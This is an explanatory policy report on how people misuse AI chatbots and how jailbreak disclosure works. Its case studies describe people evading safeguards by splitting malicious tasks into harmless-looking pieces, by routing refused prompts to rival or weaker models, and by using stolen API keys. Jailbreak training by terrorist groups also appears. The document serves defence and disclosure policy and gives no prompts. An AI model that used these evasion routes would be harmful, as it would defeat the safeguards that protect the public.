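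By 2026 the main change was speed. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, went from one stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A lone French-speaking hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, among them European political parties and media outlets. The hacktivist ran the campaign for a month on stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software, so the traffic blended in with that of real customers and banning the hacktivist's own accounts would not have stopped it.

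Some of this misuse hardly required a jailbreak. One Chinese studio ran dating apps on which more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks, and each exchange looked like ordinary role-play. Claude did refuse nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but its safeguards did less well when the developer broke the work into small, harmless-looking pieces.

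Anthropic gives little detail on how it first detected these operations. The logs are strong evidence of what users asked for. The evidence of damage is more mixed because some of it is based on the criminals' boasts. Anthropic also selected the most notable cases, so we can't tell from them how common such misuse is.

### Boko Haram

The evidence on terrorists comes from Antonia Juelich, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University. She held 57 interviews with 27 former Boko Haram members in north-east Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that the Islamic State has offered training in jailbreaking since 2023 and has taught Boko Haram commanders how to get past safety filters. Both factions of Boko Haram set up AI units and used at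 least six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek.

Juelich writes that AI helped the group plan attacks, fix weapons and design explosive devices, and that users got round "some safeguards", as ADF Magazine quotes her. The best-corroborated episode may not have involved a jailbreak. After trenches stopped a motorcycle assault on an army base, commanders reportedly asked a chatbot how riders could jump them. Eighteen fighters died while practising and eight learned the jump, and a later assault crossed the trenches. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1624* matches this account to a news report of an attack on the town of Kukawa in November 2024.

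Former fighters' testimony is good evidence that the training and the AI units existed, particularly where several people describe them independently. It is much weaker evidence of uplift, because without the chat logs nobody can tell exactly what the chatbots answered or whether an older manual would have worked as well. Most of the methods the interviewees described date from before 2025, so they may no longer work. If the interviews are right, the group continued for well over a year and the companies' monitoring did not stop it.

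### Displacement

An attacker who runs into a stronger safeguard can give up, keep trying or switch to something else, which is called displacement. The alternative may be a rival company's chatbot, an older model from the same company or an open-weight model on the attacker's own computers. FAR.AI reported hundredfold differences between chatbots in the cost of a jailbreak, which makes some rivals attractive.

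An Anthropic investigation gives unusually direct evidence of what people use when a model refuses. In May 2026, one of the company's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research aimed to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. The investigation led to a platform that would normally have handled the request, and that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform's developer had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the prompts Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the developer regained access within days. The developer later added a test that failed if such a prompt reached Claude.

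Another researcher, who was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, turned to weaker Claude models instead of leaving Claude. Classifiers on the stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher did all of it on two of Anthropic's weakest. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mostly clerical help over several weeks and thousands of messages. The company does not say that either group of scientists meant harm, and it is judging its own safeguards here. But if the estimate is right, the researcher lost most of the uplift by moving to weaker models.

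Other users set up their work so that a ban has little effect. A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models. Banning the consultant stopped further development, but the surveillance continued.

Nobody knows what share of attackers switch. People who give up can't be told apart from the merely curious, so collections of cases like these exaggerate switching. But they also miss people who move to a private copy of an open-weight model, because the developer can't see that happen, which biases the count the other way. Apart from one campaign to copy Claude's abilities, none of the misuse in the 2026 report involved the stronger models, Claude Fable and Mythos. The safeguards may have worked, the attackers may have found weaker models good enough, or Anthropic may have missed some cases.

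### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models are the hardest alternative to close off, because nobody can ban their users or patch downloaded copies. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that the best of them trail closed models by 4 to 7 months in cyber capability, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

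AISI compared open-weight and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks against company networks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. In the simulated attacks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. The networks also had no active defenders. Safeguards barely interfered with the open-weight models. A long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with Opus 4.5.

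Other estimates are close to AISI's. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months in October 2026, with the newer GLM-5.3 leading the open models. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The tests differ, so Epoch AI's higher figure does not mean the gap is widening again.

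How much ability a lag of several months represents depends on how fast models are improving. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks the best models can reliably complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, doubled every 4.7 months. At that pace, a model 4 months behind the leader can handle tasks about 55% as long, and a model 7 months behind about 36%. The real gap may be larger, because Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend by a wide margin.

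An attacker shut out of every closed model could still use a capable open-weight one. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. In November 2026 the evaluation company Vals tested models on simulated company networks. DeepSeek's open-weight model reached 73% of the goals and a restricted OpenAI model reached 81%, according to *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, Mediafax's Romanian summary of reporting by *WIRED*. The gap was larger in the harder of two scenarios, where DeepSeek's model reached 21 of 31 goals and OpenAI's reached 27.

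*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) agrees with Western cybersecurity agencies that it is too late to keep powerful hacking abilities away from malicious users. This is probably true of any fixed level of ability, because it becomes freely available within a year. It is less convincing for the best model at a given moment. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed, and people rarely go to such trouble for something they could match with a free download. The trade in stolen API keys is weaker evidence of demand for the best models, because thieves also want free computing power and a way to hide behind someone else's account.

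### How much protection survives

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 100 attackers use the same closed model. Half of them jailbreak it, and each success does 10 units of harm, for a total of 500. The developer then hardens the model's safeguards, and only 5% of attackers succeed. If nobody switches to another tool, harm falls to 50 units, so hardening has prevented 450.

Now suppose some attackers switch to an open-weight model that refuses nothing. All of them succeed, but the model is less capable, so each does less harm. The table shows how much of the 450 units of protection remains.

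| Share who switch | Total harm if each switcher does 1 unit | Protection left | Total harm if each switcher does 4 units | Protection left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 100% | 50 | 100% |
| 50% | 75 | 94% | 225 | 61% |
| 80% | 90 | 91% | 330 | 38% |
| 100% | 100 | 89% | 400 | 22% |

If the alternative to a jailbroken model is poor, safeguards keep most of their protective effect even if every user switches to it. The effect depends heavily on the share of users who switch when the alternative is fairly good.

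The developer would see a much larger improvement in its own logs. When 80% switch to the better alternative, harm through the hardened model falls by 98%, from 500 units to 10, but total harm falls by only 34%.

Hardening can even increase harm. Before it, each attacker did 5 units of harm on average, because half of them failed. If everyone who switched to the open-weight model could do more than 5 units with it, switching would increase the harm they do. But the open-weight model would have served those attackers better from the start, so they must have overlooked it. A beginner could plausibly do that, but an intelligence service is much less likely to.

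Even if nobody finds a new jailbreak, a closed model's safeguards also prevent less harm as open-weight models improve, because people who switch to those models can do more with them. The harm each of them does might rise from 1 unit to 4, for example. A developer can keep attackers some months behind only by guarding each new model as effectively as the last.

### Where hardening one model lowers total harm

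Hardening does the most good when the alternatives are much worse and the attacker cannot make up the difference. The best example is a novice who wants a biological weapon, because they need expert help and are unlikely to notice a weaker model's mistakes. But the alternatives may not stay much worse. The non-profit SaferAI found the open-weight model GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on both biology and cyber tasks, and the model refused none of the risky tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. AISI's estimate of the lag covers only cyber capability.

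Trained scientists in state laboratories are harder to stop, because they can supply much of the expertise themselves and send refused questions to another model. Hardening the best model against jailbreaks still deprives them of its help, which probably slows their work.

In cybersecurity, hardening models against jailbreaks helps most with abilities that only the newest models have, such as finding serious unknown flaws in large numbers. It delays most criminals and some state groups by several months, and total harm falls if defenders use those months to find and fix the flaws. Older and open-weight models are already good enough for phishing, fake personas and routine malware, so hardening one more model against these uses mostly moves them to other models, and it also gets in the way of legitimate users.

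A group like Boko Haram, which already uses several chatbots, would lose little if only one of them improved its safeguards. It would lose more if all the popular ones did, since fighters in the field probably cannot run a large model themselves. Even then, the group could still get help with ordinary problems, such as getting a motorcycle across a ditch, which no sensible safeguard would block.

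## Whether publishing a jailbreak helps attackers or defenders more

An attacker who can't find a jailbreak may still be able to copy one. People who mean no harm, such as academics, hobbyists and paid testers, largely determine how many jailbreaks are available to copy.

Someone who finds a jailbreak in good faith has roughly five choices. They can keep quiet. They can report it privately to the developer and never publish. They can tell the developer first and publish after a fix or an agreed delay, which is called coordinated disclosure. They can publish part of the finding, such as the fact that a certain kind of attack works, without the prompts. Or they can publish everything at once. Secrecy agreements often rule out the middle options, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many finders respond by posting their jailbreaks on X.

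### Counting attacker-weeks

A simple test compares these choices by the harm that attackers can do before the developer fixes the problem:

**harm before the fix ∝ attackers who hold the technique × weeks it keeps working**

Suppose three attackers have already found a jailbreak when a researcher finds it too. If the researcher reports it privately and the developer takes four weeks to fix it, the three attackers can use it for a total of 12 attacker-weeks. If the researcher publishes everything, the developer hurries and fixes it in one week, but 300 attackers can use it during that week, which is 300 attacker-weeks. The table adds numbers for the other choices, and all the numbers are invented.

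| Choice | Attackers who hold it | Weeks until the fix | Attacker-weeks before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence (the developer eventually finds it alone) | 3 | 50 | 150 |
| Private report | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Coordinated disclosure | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Partial publication | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Full publication | 300 | 1 | 300 |

Full publication and a private report give attackers equal use of the jailbreak only if the developer would ignore the report for about 100 weeks, or nearly two years, since 3 × 100 = 300. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, in October 2025 and had received only an automated reply by the following August. If the jailbreak worked throughout those roughly 40 weeks, three attackers would have had about 120 attacker-weeks of use, less than half of 300.

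The break-even point is sensitive to two assumptions, one of which is that no other attacker finds the jailbreak in the meantime. If another attacker finds it every ten weeks, publication breaks even after about 53 weeks of neglect.

The sum's other assumption, that all attackers are equally dangerous, matters more. People who found a jailbreak themselves are probably more capable than people who copied it from a post. Suppose a copier does one unit of harm a week and each of the original three attackers does 20. The three do 60 units a week, and publication adds 297 copiers, bringing the weekly total to 357. A private report that the developer ignores for six weeks allows about as much harm as publication followed by a fix within a week. So publication looks much better when a few serious attackers already have the technique and the newcomers are mostly curious. It looks worst when the newcomers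 include people who want to do serious harm and lack only the know-how.

Coordinated disclosure scores as well as a private report in the table because the table counts attacker-weeks only until the fix. Patches for jailbreaks are rarely complete. If the jailbreak still works a tenth as often on the patched model, 300 people who read the publication get the equivalent of 30 attacker-weeks every week, more than the total under a private report. Someone who plans to publish after a fix therefore needs to know whether the fix also stops close variants.

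### Pressure and lessons

The test leaves out two benefits of publication. Publication can push a developer to handle the next report faster, and other defenders can learn from it.

A threat to publish may create pressure to fix a flaw even if no one carries it out. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) analysed the protected period, the time a software vendor gets to release a patch before the flaw becomes public. The length of this period indirectly affects how fast the vendor works and how good the patch is. Whoever sets the deadline can therefore influence both, as can CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, when it sets one.

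We can use the same invented attackers to work out when a deadline is worth setting. Suppose a developer would take 40 weeks to fix a privately reported jailbreak, which allows 120 attacker-weeks. If the developer instead meets a 12-week deadline, the total falls to 36. If the developer misses it, the finder publishes, the fix follows a week later, and the total is 336. On average, the deadline reduces harm as long as the developer misses it less than 28% of the time. A deadline is therefore a good way to speed up a slow developer, but a poor choice if the developer can't fix the problem at all.

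There is less evidence that embarrassment makes companies build safer products. Rescorla's 2004 paper on software, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, found no good data for such an effect and some anecdotes against it. In AI, Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why Anthropic accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks on more open terms than reports of biological and chemical weapons jailbreaks. But most of that pressure came from the US government's order against Fable 5, so this case is weak evidence of what a post on social media would achieve.

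It is easier to see how publication helps other defenders. FAR.AI built its leaderboard mostly from public techniques, and Maple and colleagues took the attacks in the MLCommons benchmark from academic papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. Neither test could exist in its present form if everyone who found a jailbreak had kept it private. Still, testers can be given the prompts they need without making them public. The case for publishing a working prompt, rather than a description of the weakness, therefore depends on reaching defenders whom nobody would think to include in a private exchange.

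### What happened when people published software flaws

Software security researchers have argued about disclosure for decades and have some data. Their studies are relevant to two parts of the attacker-weeks test: how many more attackers exploit a flaw after it is published, and how likely attackers are to find it if nobody publishes it.

In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras looked for zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws that nobody has yet disclosed. They took records of files downloaded by 11 million real computers and searched them for malware that had exploited flaws before their disclosure. According to Dark Reading's *Zero-Day Attacks Long-Lived, Presage Mass Exploitation*, they found 18 such attacks, 11 of them previously unknown to the industry. The attacks had gone on for between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, averaging 312 days. As the headline suggests, exploitation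 tended to become much wider after disclosure.

Disclosure attracts many more attackers, but a small group can also exploit a secret flaw for a long time. Over 312 days, or about 45 weeks, the three attackers in the example would accumulate 134 attacker-weeks, far more than the 12 that a prompt private report allows. The average covers only flaws whose exploitation left traces in the data, so it excludes the many flaws that attackers never find.

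The risk also depends on how much of a jailbreak the finder publishes. Rescorla cites work by Browne and colleagues, who found that break-ins stayed fairly rare while only a description of a flaw was available and rose dramatically once someone released a tool to exploit it. A jailbreak prompt is often such a tool, so publishing it gives attackers what they need. The break-in finding is probably the best empirical reason to think that partial publication is much safer than full publication, though it comes from attacks on computers more than 20 years ago.

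### Whether attackers would have found the flaw anyway

Rescorla's paper remains the classic case for keeping quiet. It compares two histories of a flaw. In one, a well-meaning researcher finds it first, and the vendor announces the flaw and the fix together. Attackers learn of it from the announcement and exploit users who are slow to install the fix. In the other, an attacker finds it first and exploits it privately until somebody notices, after which the public phase follows as before. If the probability that an attacker rediscovers the flaw is p, disclosure reduces the expected harm only when:

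**p × (harm from private use + harm from public use) > harm from public use**

If private use of a jailbreak does a quarter as much harm as public use, publishing it reduces expected harm only when the chance that attackers would otherwise find it and it would later become public exceeds 80%. The threshold is high because publishing guarantees a period of public use that silence might prevent.

To estimate p, Rescorla asked whether flaws run out. An attacker has a good chance of finding any particular flaw if a program contains few and researchers are steadily using them up, but a tiny chance if the supply is practically endless. Rescorla's cleaned data from ICAT, a US government index of software flaws, contained 1,391 flaws with usable dates. The rate of discovery did not decline significantly in four widely used operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, which had 111 flaws in the data.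 When flaws were grouped by the year they were introduced, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Even an analysis deliberately tilted in favour of disclosure implied that half the flaws would remain undiscovered after about two and a half years.

Rescorla also considered the case where attackers eventually find every flaw. Keeping a flaw secret would still delay the harm, and people generally prefer later harm to earlier harm. Disclosure would then be worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker were between 12% and about 50% worse than discovery by a researcher, depending on how strong that preference is. Rescorla thought even the lower figure unlikely, partly because observers at the time believed that secret flaws leaked within about a month. The later average of 312 days considerably weakens that part of the argument.

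Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), challenged the claim that flaws do not run out. They doubted the ICAT data, which often missed older affected versions and so made flaws look younger than they were. Instead, they traced 140 flaws through 7.5 years of source code for OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security. Of these flaws, 87 were there at the start. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. Their model suggested that people had found about 68% of all the original flaws by the end.

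The decline was slow, however. Half of the reported original flaws took at least 2.6 years to find. A 2005 paper by Ozment had found a faster decline in a smaller data set. Ozment and Schechter also couldn't measure how hard people were looking for flaws, so some of the decline might reflect fading interest in old code. Together with Rescorla's results, the study suggests that a dedicated team can deplete the flaws in one carefully maintained system over several years, but it doesn't show that most software works this way.

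Neither study observed rediscovery directly. When a reader objected that different people tend to find the same bugs, Rescorla conceded that this was an open question. Ablon and Bogart later measured rediscovery in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), using a private collection of zero-day flaws from 2002 to 2016. CyberScoop reported that other people had found only 0.87% of the flaws after 90 days, about 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. A flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years on average.

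These rates cover only rediscoveries that became public, which weakens the strong support they seem to give for keeping flaws secret. Ablon and Bogart could not count cases in which a second attacker found a flaw and told no one. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, they also acknowledge that their sample was small and perhaps unusual.

Jailbreaks probably differ from these flaws in how often people rediscover them. FAR.AI's random search could find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for about $58. Attackers would probably rediscover a jailbreak that cheap within days, so keeping it secret protects hardly anyone. Far fewer people could independently find a jailbreak that takes a government team hours of work against GPT-5.6 Sol. There seems to be no equivalent of the 5.7% figure for jailbreaks. Developers could produce one by publishing how often two people independently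 report the same jailbreak.

A second difference favours reporting a jailbreak to the developer. Rescorla's argument against disclosure depends on the vendor announcing the fix, because users have to install it and attackers can read the announcement too. A developer who hosts a model can change it for every user overnight without announcing it. This mostly removes the harm that made Rescorla prefer silence, and the argument that remains is against publishing the jailbreak, not against telling the developer.

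### Why AI might favour attackers

Before jailbreaks became common, AI researchers borrowed arguments about publication from software security. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the release of its largest GPT-2 models for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake text. Critics replied that attackers would build such models anyway, that defenders needed to study the threat, and that secrecy was no real protection.

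Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that this reasoning suits software much better than AI. A programmer can often patch a software flaw within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely and reaches users through automatic updates. AI misuse tends to exploit ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no update can remove.

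Detecting AI-generated content helps less than one might hope. "Defending Against Neural Fake News" introduced Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, and found that the articles left after removing those its detector caught were harder to detect. The detector needed many new examples to catch up.

Shevlane and Dafoe also argue that a publication mainly helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use it but couldn't have worked it out for themselves. The size of that zone depends on what the researcher releases, since a paper without code helps skilled readers and a ready-made tool helps almost anyone. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse on balance in a significant share of cases, and more often than in computer security. They set aside the general benefits of open science, which could still outweigh the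 harm.

Their argument only partly fits jailbreaks, which they were not writing about. The owner of a hosted model can change it centrally, without users having to install anything, which makes jailbreaks even easier to deal with than most software flaws. But patches are incomplete, and copying a prompt takes almost no skill, as Creo and colleagues warned, so the Goldilocks zone includes beginners.

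Publishing a jailbreak is riskier when it works on several companies' models, because attackers can move to whichever model is still vulnerable. The weeks in the test therefore run until the slowest developer has fixed the problem. Suppose the finder privately tells all the affected developers, and the slowest takes 20 weeks. The three original attackers then have 60 attacker-weeks. If publication cuts the slowest developer's time to five weeks but raises the number of attackers to 300, they have 1,500 attacker-weeks.

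Telling developers privately is harder than it sounds, because a secrecy agreement with one developer may not clearly allow the finder to tell the others. Publication reaches every developer at once, but with these numbers it would still do more harm than leaving the slowest developer uninformed for several years, unless the original attackers were far more dangerous than the copiers.

Jailbreaks don't always transfer, though. None of the universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI found for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro worked reliably on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Whoever finds a jailbreak can usually test whether it transfers before deciding what to publish. A technique that also works on the best-guarded models is much more useful to attackers than one that works only on models with the weakest safeguards, which adds little to what they could learn from existing collections.

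Shevlane and Dafoe's argument fits open-weight models most closely, since nobody can patch the copies already in use. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar case from 2003, when a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. If 300 people learn a jailbreak for an open-weight model and keep using it for two years, that adds up to more than 31,000 attacker-weeks.

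That number exaggerates the harm. People who run an open-weight model themselves can already remove its refusals, so a jailbreak gives them little. It mainly helps people who use the model through someone else's website or app, and the operator of that service can add a classifier after reading about the attack. The main danger of publishing is that an attack developed on an open-weight model may also work on a closed one. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that attacks often fail to transfer this way, but whoever finds an attack can't know in advance whether it will.

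People who find jailbreaks often defend publishing them by saying that someone else would soon have done so. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse. If another group will publish next month, going first adds only a month of harm, but when every group reasons this way, they all publish immediately. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

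### What MLCommons releases and what it keeps back

MLCommons had to settle these questions for its 2026 benchmark of open-weight models, and its rules are among the most detailed in the field. Maple and colleagues treat every release as irreversible and judge it by the worst realistic harm rather than the expected harm. They consider how severe a weakness is, whether it transfers to other models, whether attackers can exploit it at scale and whether anyone can patch it. For each type of harm, they also ask whether attackers mainly lack information or physical materials.

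| | Published | Kept for authorised reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Broad categories | Names of the attacks, prompts, templates, code |
| Results | Overall grade and resilience gap for each model; results by type of harm and by category of attack for all models together | Results for each model by type of harm or category of attack |
| Grading | Stages, scoring rules, measured error rates | The grading models, their prompts and thresholds |

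Because MLCommons keeps the full evidence, approved auditors can check its claims, and one member organisation has already reviewed how the attacks work. Government researchers did something similar with an attack of their own. They warned developers first, then published the attack but withheld the details.

Some of the secrecy protects the test more than the public. All the attacks in the benchmark come from existing work, so a determined attacker could find the originals. The withheld material would add a tested selection, with evidence of which attack works best on which model. Publishing it would also let developers train their models on the exact prompts, which would raise the models' scores without making them any safer. Other benchmarks are more open despite that risk. JailbreakBench, for instance, requires people who submit attacks to make them public so that others can reproduce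 the results.

How much MLCommons publishes about a subject depends on more than how dangerous it is. For weapons capable of mass harm, it expects never to publish more than combined results for all models, because a lack of specialised knowledge holds attackers back. Child protection experts advised that publishing each model's results on child sexual exploitation would help the organisations that respond to such abuse, and MLCommons plans to do so in later versions.

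MLCommons has not yet published each model's results by type of harm because the numbers are too uncertain. The benchmark has only 24 basic requests for each type, and its automatic graders make more mistakes than MLCommons considers acceptable. A member organisation proposed publishing results this sensitive only with margins of error, and MLCommons agreed. For now, a company choosing among the tested models can see which ones lose the most safety under attack overall, but not which one is most likely to help with a weapon.

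## How jailbreaks are reported and graded

Reporting a jailbreak privately usually leaves attackers the least opportunity to use it, provided that someone at the company reads the report and acts on it. In late 2026, how likely that is depends heavily on which company made the model and what kind of harm the jailbreak enables.

### Where a finder can send a report

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic and OpenAI are the only leading developers with a concrete way for outsiders to report jailbreaks. Both run bounty programmes, which pay people for the flaws they report. Their models also resisted attacks best in FAR.AI's tests.

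OpenAI's biology bounty grew out of occasional private campaigns. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened for applications in April 2026, offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got the model to answer five biosafety questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into a permanent private programme, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward to $50,000. Testers still have to apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

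The April challenge was fairly strict. A technique that needed new wording for each question would fail, although a patient attacker could still use it. OpenAI may pay smaller sums for such partial successes.

The reward is small compared with what OpenAI pays for conventional security flaws. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) puts the top payment for those at nearly $172,000. The jailbreak bounty may not cover the cost of finding a jailbreak. Someone who spent $14,200, FAR.AI's minimum estimate for a random search against GPT-5.6 Sol, would need at least a 28% chance of the full reward to break even, before counting their own time.

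Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* also requires an application. It pays for jailbreaks of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen requests about weapons of mass destruction. An earlier round, announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, let researchers attack new classifiers so that Anthropic could fix the flaws they found before deployment. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounties as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but OpenAI's page mentions only biology. Someone who gets chemical weapons advice out of GPT-5.6 therefore has no obvious way to be paid for reporting it.

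Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks is much more open. The company set it up on HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws, after the US government's order against Fable 5, and invites security researchers to report any cyber jailbreak they find in that model. Anthropic doesn't pay them or make them sign an NDA. They may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and they may tell other developers whose models have the same weakness.

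Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* quotes OpenAI as saying that jailbreaks are out of scope for its public safety programme. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* allows case-by-case exceptions when a flaw leads directly to user harm and has a specific remedy. A jailbreak that helps someone attack a stranger's network may not meet those conditions.

| Developer and type of jailbreak | Who can report | Reward | Secrecy |
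|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Accepted applicants | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | NDA with no end date |
| Anthropic, weapons of mass destruction | Accepted applicants | Sliding scale | NDA with no end date |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | No NDA; finder agrees timing of publication |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI | Programmes exclude jailbreaks | None | No agreed terms |

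Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the alternatives that Google offers. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and mark it as unsafe, or fill in a legal form explaining why the content was unlawful in their country. Neither option lets users describe how they got the answer or find out whether anyone acted on the report. SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. Barton-Cooper's jailbreak report to that address included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

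Published safety grades are a poor guide to how well companies handle jailbreak reports. In summer 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. Google's reporting channel is far weaker than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, so the grade must depend mostly on other things.

### Why companies separate jailbreaks from bugs

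Google has no disclosure programme for jailbreaks because, in its view, they take long-term work to fix. OpenAI gave nearly the same reason in an older copy of its bounty rules on Bugcrowd, a platform that hosts such programmes. It described model safety problems as a poor fit because they are not discrete bugs that someone can fix directly, and it asked finders to report them on a separate form. OpenAI's present condition that a flaw should have a specific remedy seems to come from the same idea.

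One reasonable argument against paying for every jailbreak is that a bounty works best when each payment gets one flaw fixed. FAR.AI's expert produced 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, many of them presumably variants of the same few tricks, so a company that paid for each one would pay repeatedly for the same weaknesses.

Accepting reports is still worthwhile, because a report gives the developer new training examples even if a full repair takes years. OpenAI and Anthropic limit the cost by paying only for serious findings, and Anthropic's cyber channel pays no rewards.

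### Secrecy agreements

The confidentiality agreements in the two biology bounties have no time limit. OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and messages. Anthropic's stops participants from disclosing a jailbreak without the company's consent, even if the company has already fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave contrast this with the older custom in software security, where someone who found a flaw kept quiet for a few months, except to warn other affected companies privately, and then published. They quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty programme, asking why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

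The doubt about whether participants can warn other developers matters because they sign up before they know what they will find. Someone who joins OpenAI's programme and then discovers that a technique also works on Gemini may have no lawful way to tell Google, and a cautious person will say nothing.

Users of the forum Hacker News complained that participants in the GPT-5.5 bounty had no recourse if OpenAI rejected their submissions. Because the agreement covers all findings, participants would presumably have to stay silent even about jailbreaks the company had declined to pay for.

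Working outside the programmes is also risky, because probing a model for harmful answers breaks the developers' usage policies. Companies often promise not to pursue people who report security flaws in good faith, but those promises may not cover jailbreaks. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) covers vulnerabilities in the company's systems, while a separate programme handles jailbreaks of its classifiers.

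There is a good case for some secrecy, especially in biology. Dangerous instructions remain dangerous after the developer patches the model that wrote them, and details of an old jailbreak can help someone find a variant that still works. An NDA may make a company more willing to let outsiders attack unreleased safeguards, and vetting lets the company tell its own testers from real attackers when both ask about pathogens.

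None of these reasons requires permanent silence about everything. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that agreements should keep harmful answers and full prompts confidential. But they want finders to be able to inform governments and other affected developers, and to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. A company could allow this without releasing any prompts, but it would lose control over facts that may embarrass it, such as how often outsiders succeed and how long fixes take. Outsiders need those facts to judge whether safeguards are improving.

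### Self-grading and liability

Developers also decide how serious a reported jailbreak is. Anthropic sets its rewards at its sole discretion, using an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. FAR.AI tests models before release for many developers, but its chief executive, Gleave, says these developers still dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act.

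Low grades save companies money and embarrassment, but it is hard to tell whether this incentive affects their grading, because the same secrecy hides the evidence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have both had frustrating dealings with developers, so they aren't neutral observers either.

Fear of lawsuits may give companies a reason to ignore reports. Someone who sues a company for negligence generally has to show that it failed to take reasonable care, and a record that it knew of the danger helps prove this. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that this could discourage developers from documenting their models' risks. By the same logic, a company might avoid acknowledging a report in the hope of later denying that it knew about the problem.

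Staying silent could easily backfire, since the finder still has the email and a court might treat the silence as carelessness. There is also little evidence that companies behave this way. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that in April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm from advanced AI, and later withdrew its support after a public backlash. OpenAI evidently worries about liability, but it still runs one of the few reporting channels. An understaffed safety team would explain SpaceXAI's silence just as well.

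### A clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house modeled on CERT/CC, which has served as one for software flaws since 1988. Someone who finds a jailbreak would report it there instead of to a single company. Staff would verify the finder's identity, grade the jailbreak against a common rubric with help from outside specialists, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once.

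The developers would then have a limited time to fix the problem, and the clearing house could help them share training data while they did. Afterwards the finder could publish with credit and collect a bounty funded by the developers. The clearing house would also publish statistics on how many jailbreaks people report, how severe they are and how long each company takes to fix them.

If an outside body kept a dated copy of each jailbreak report, developers would lose most of the legal benefit of ignoring reports. The body could also measure how often people rediscover jailbreaks, a figure that is currently missing.

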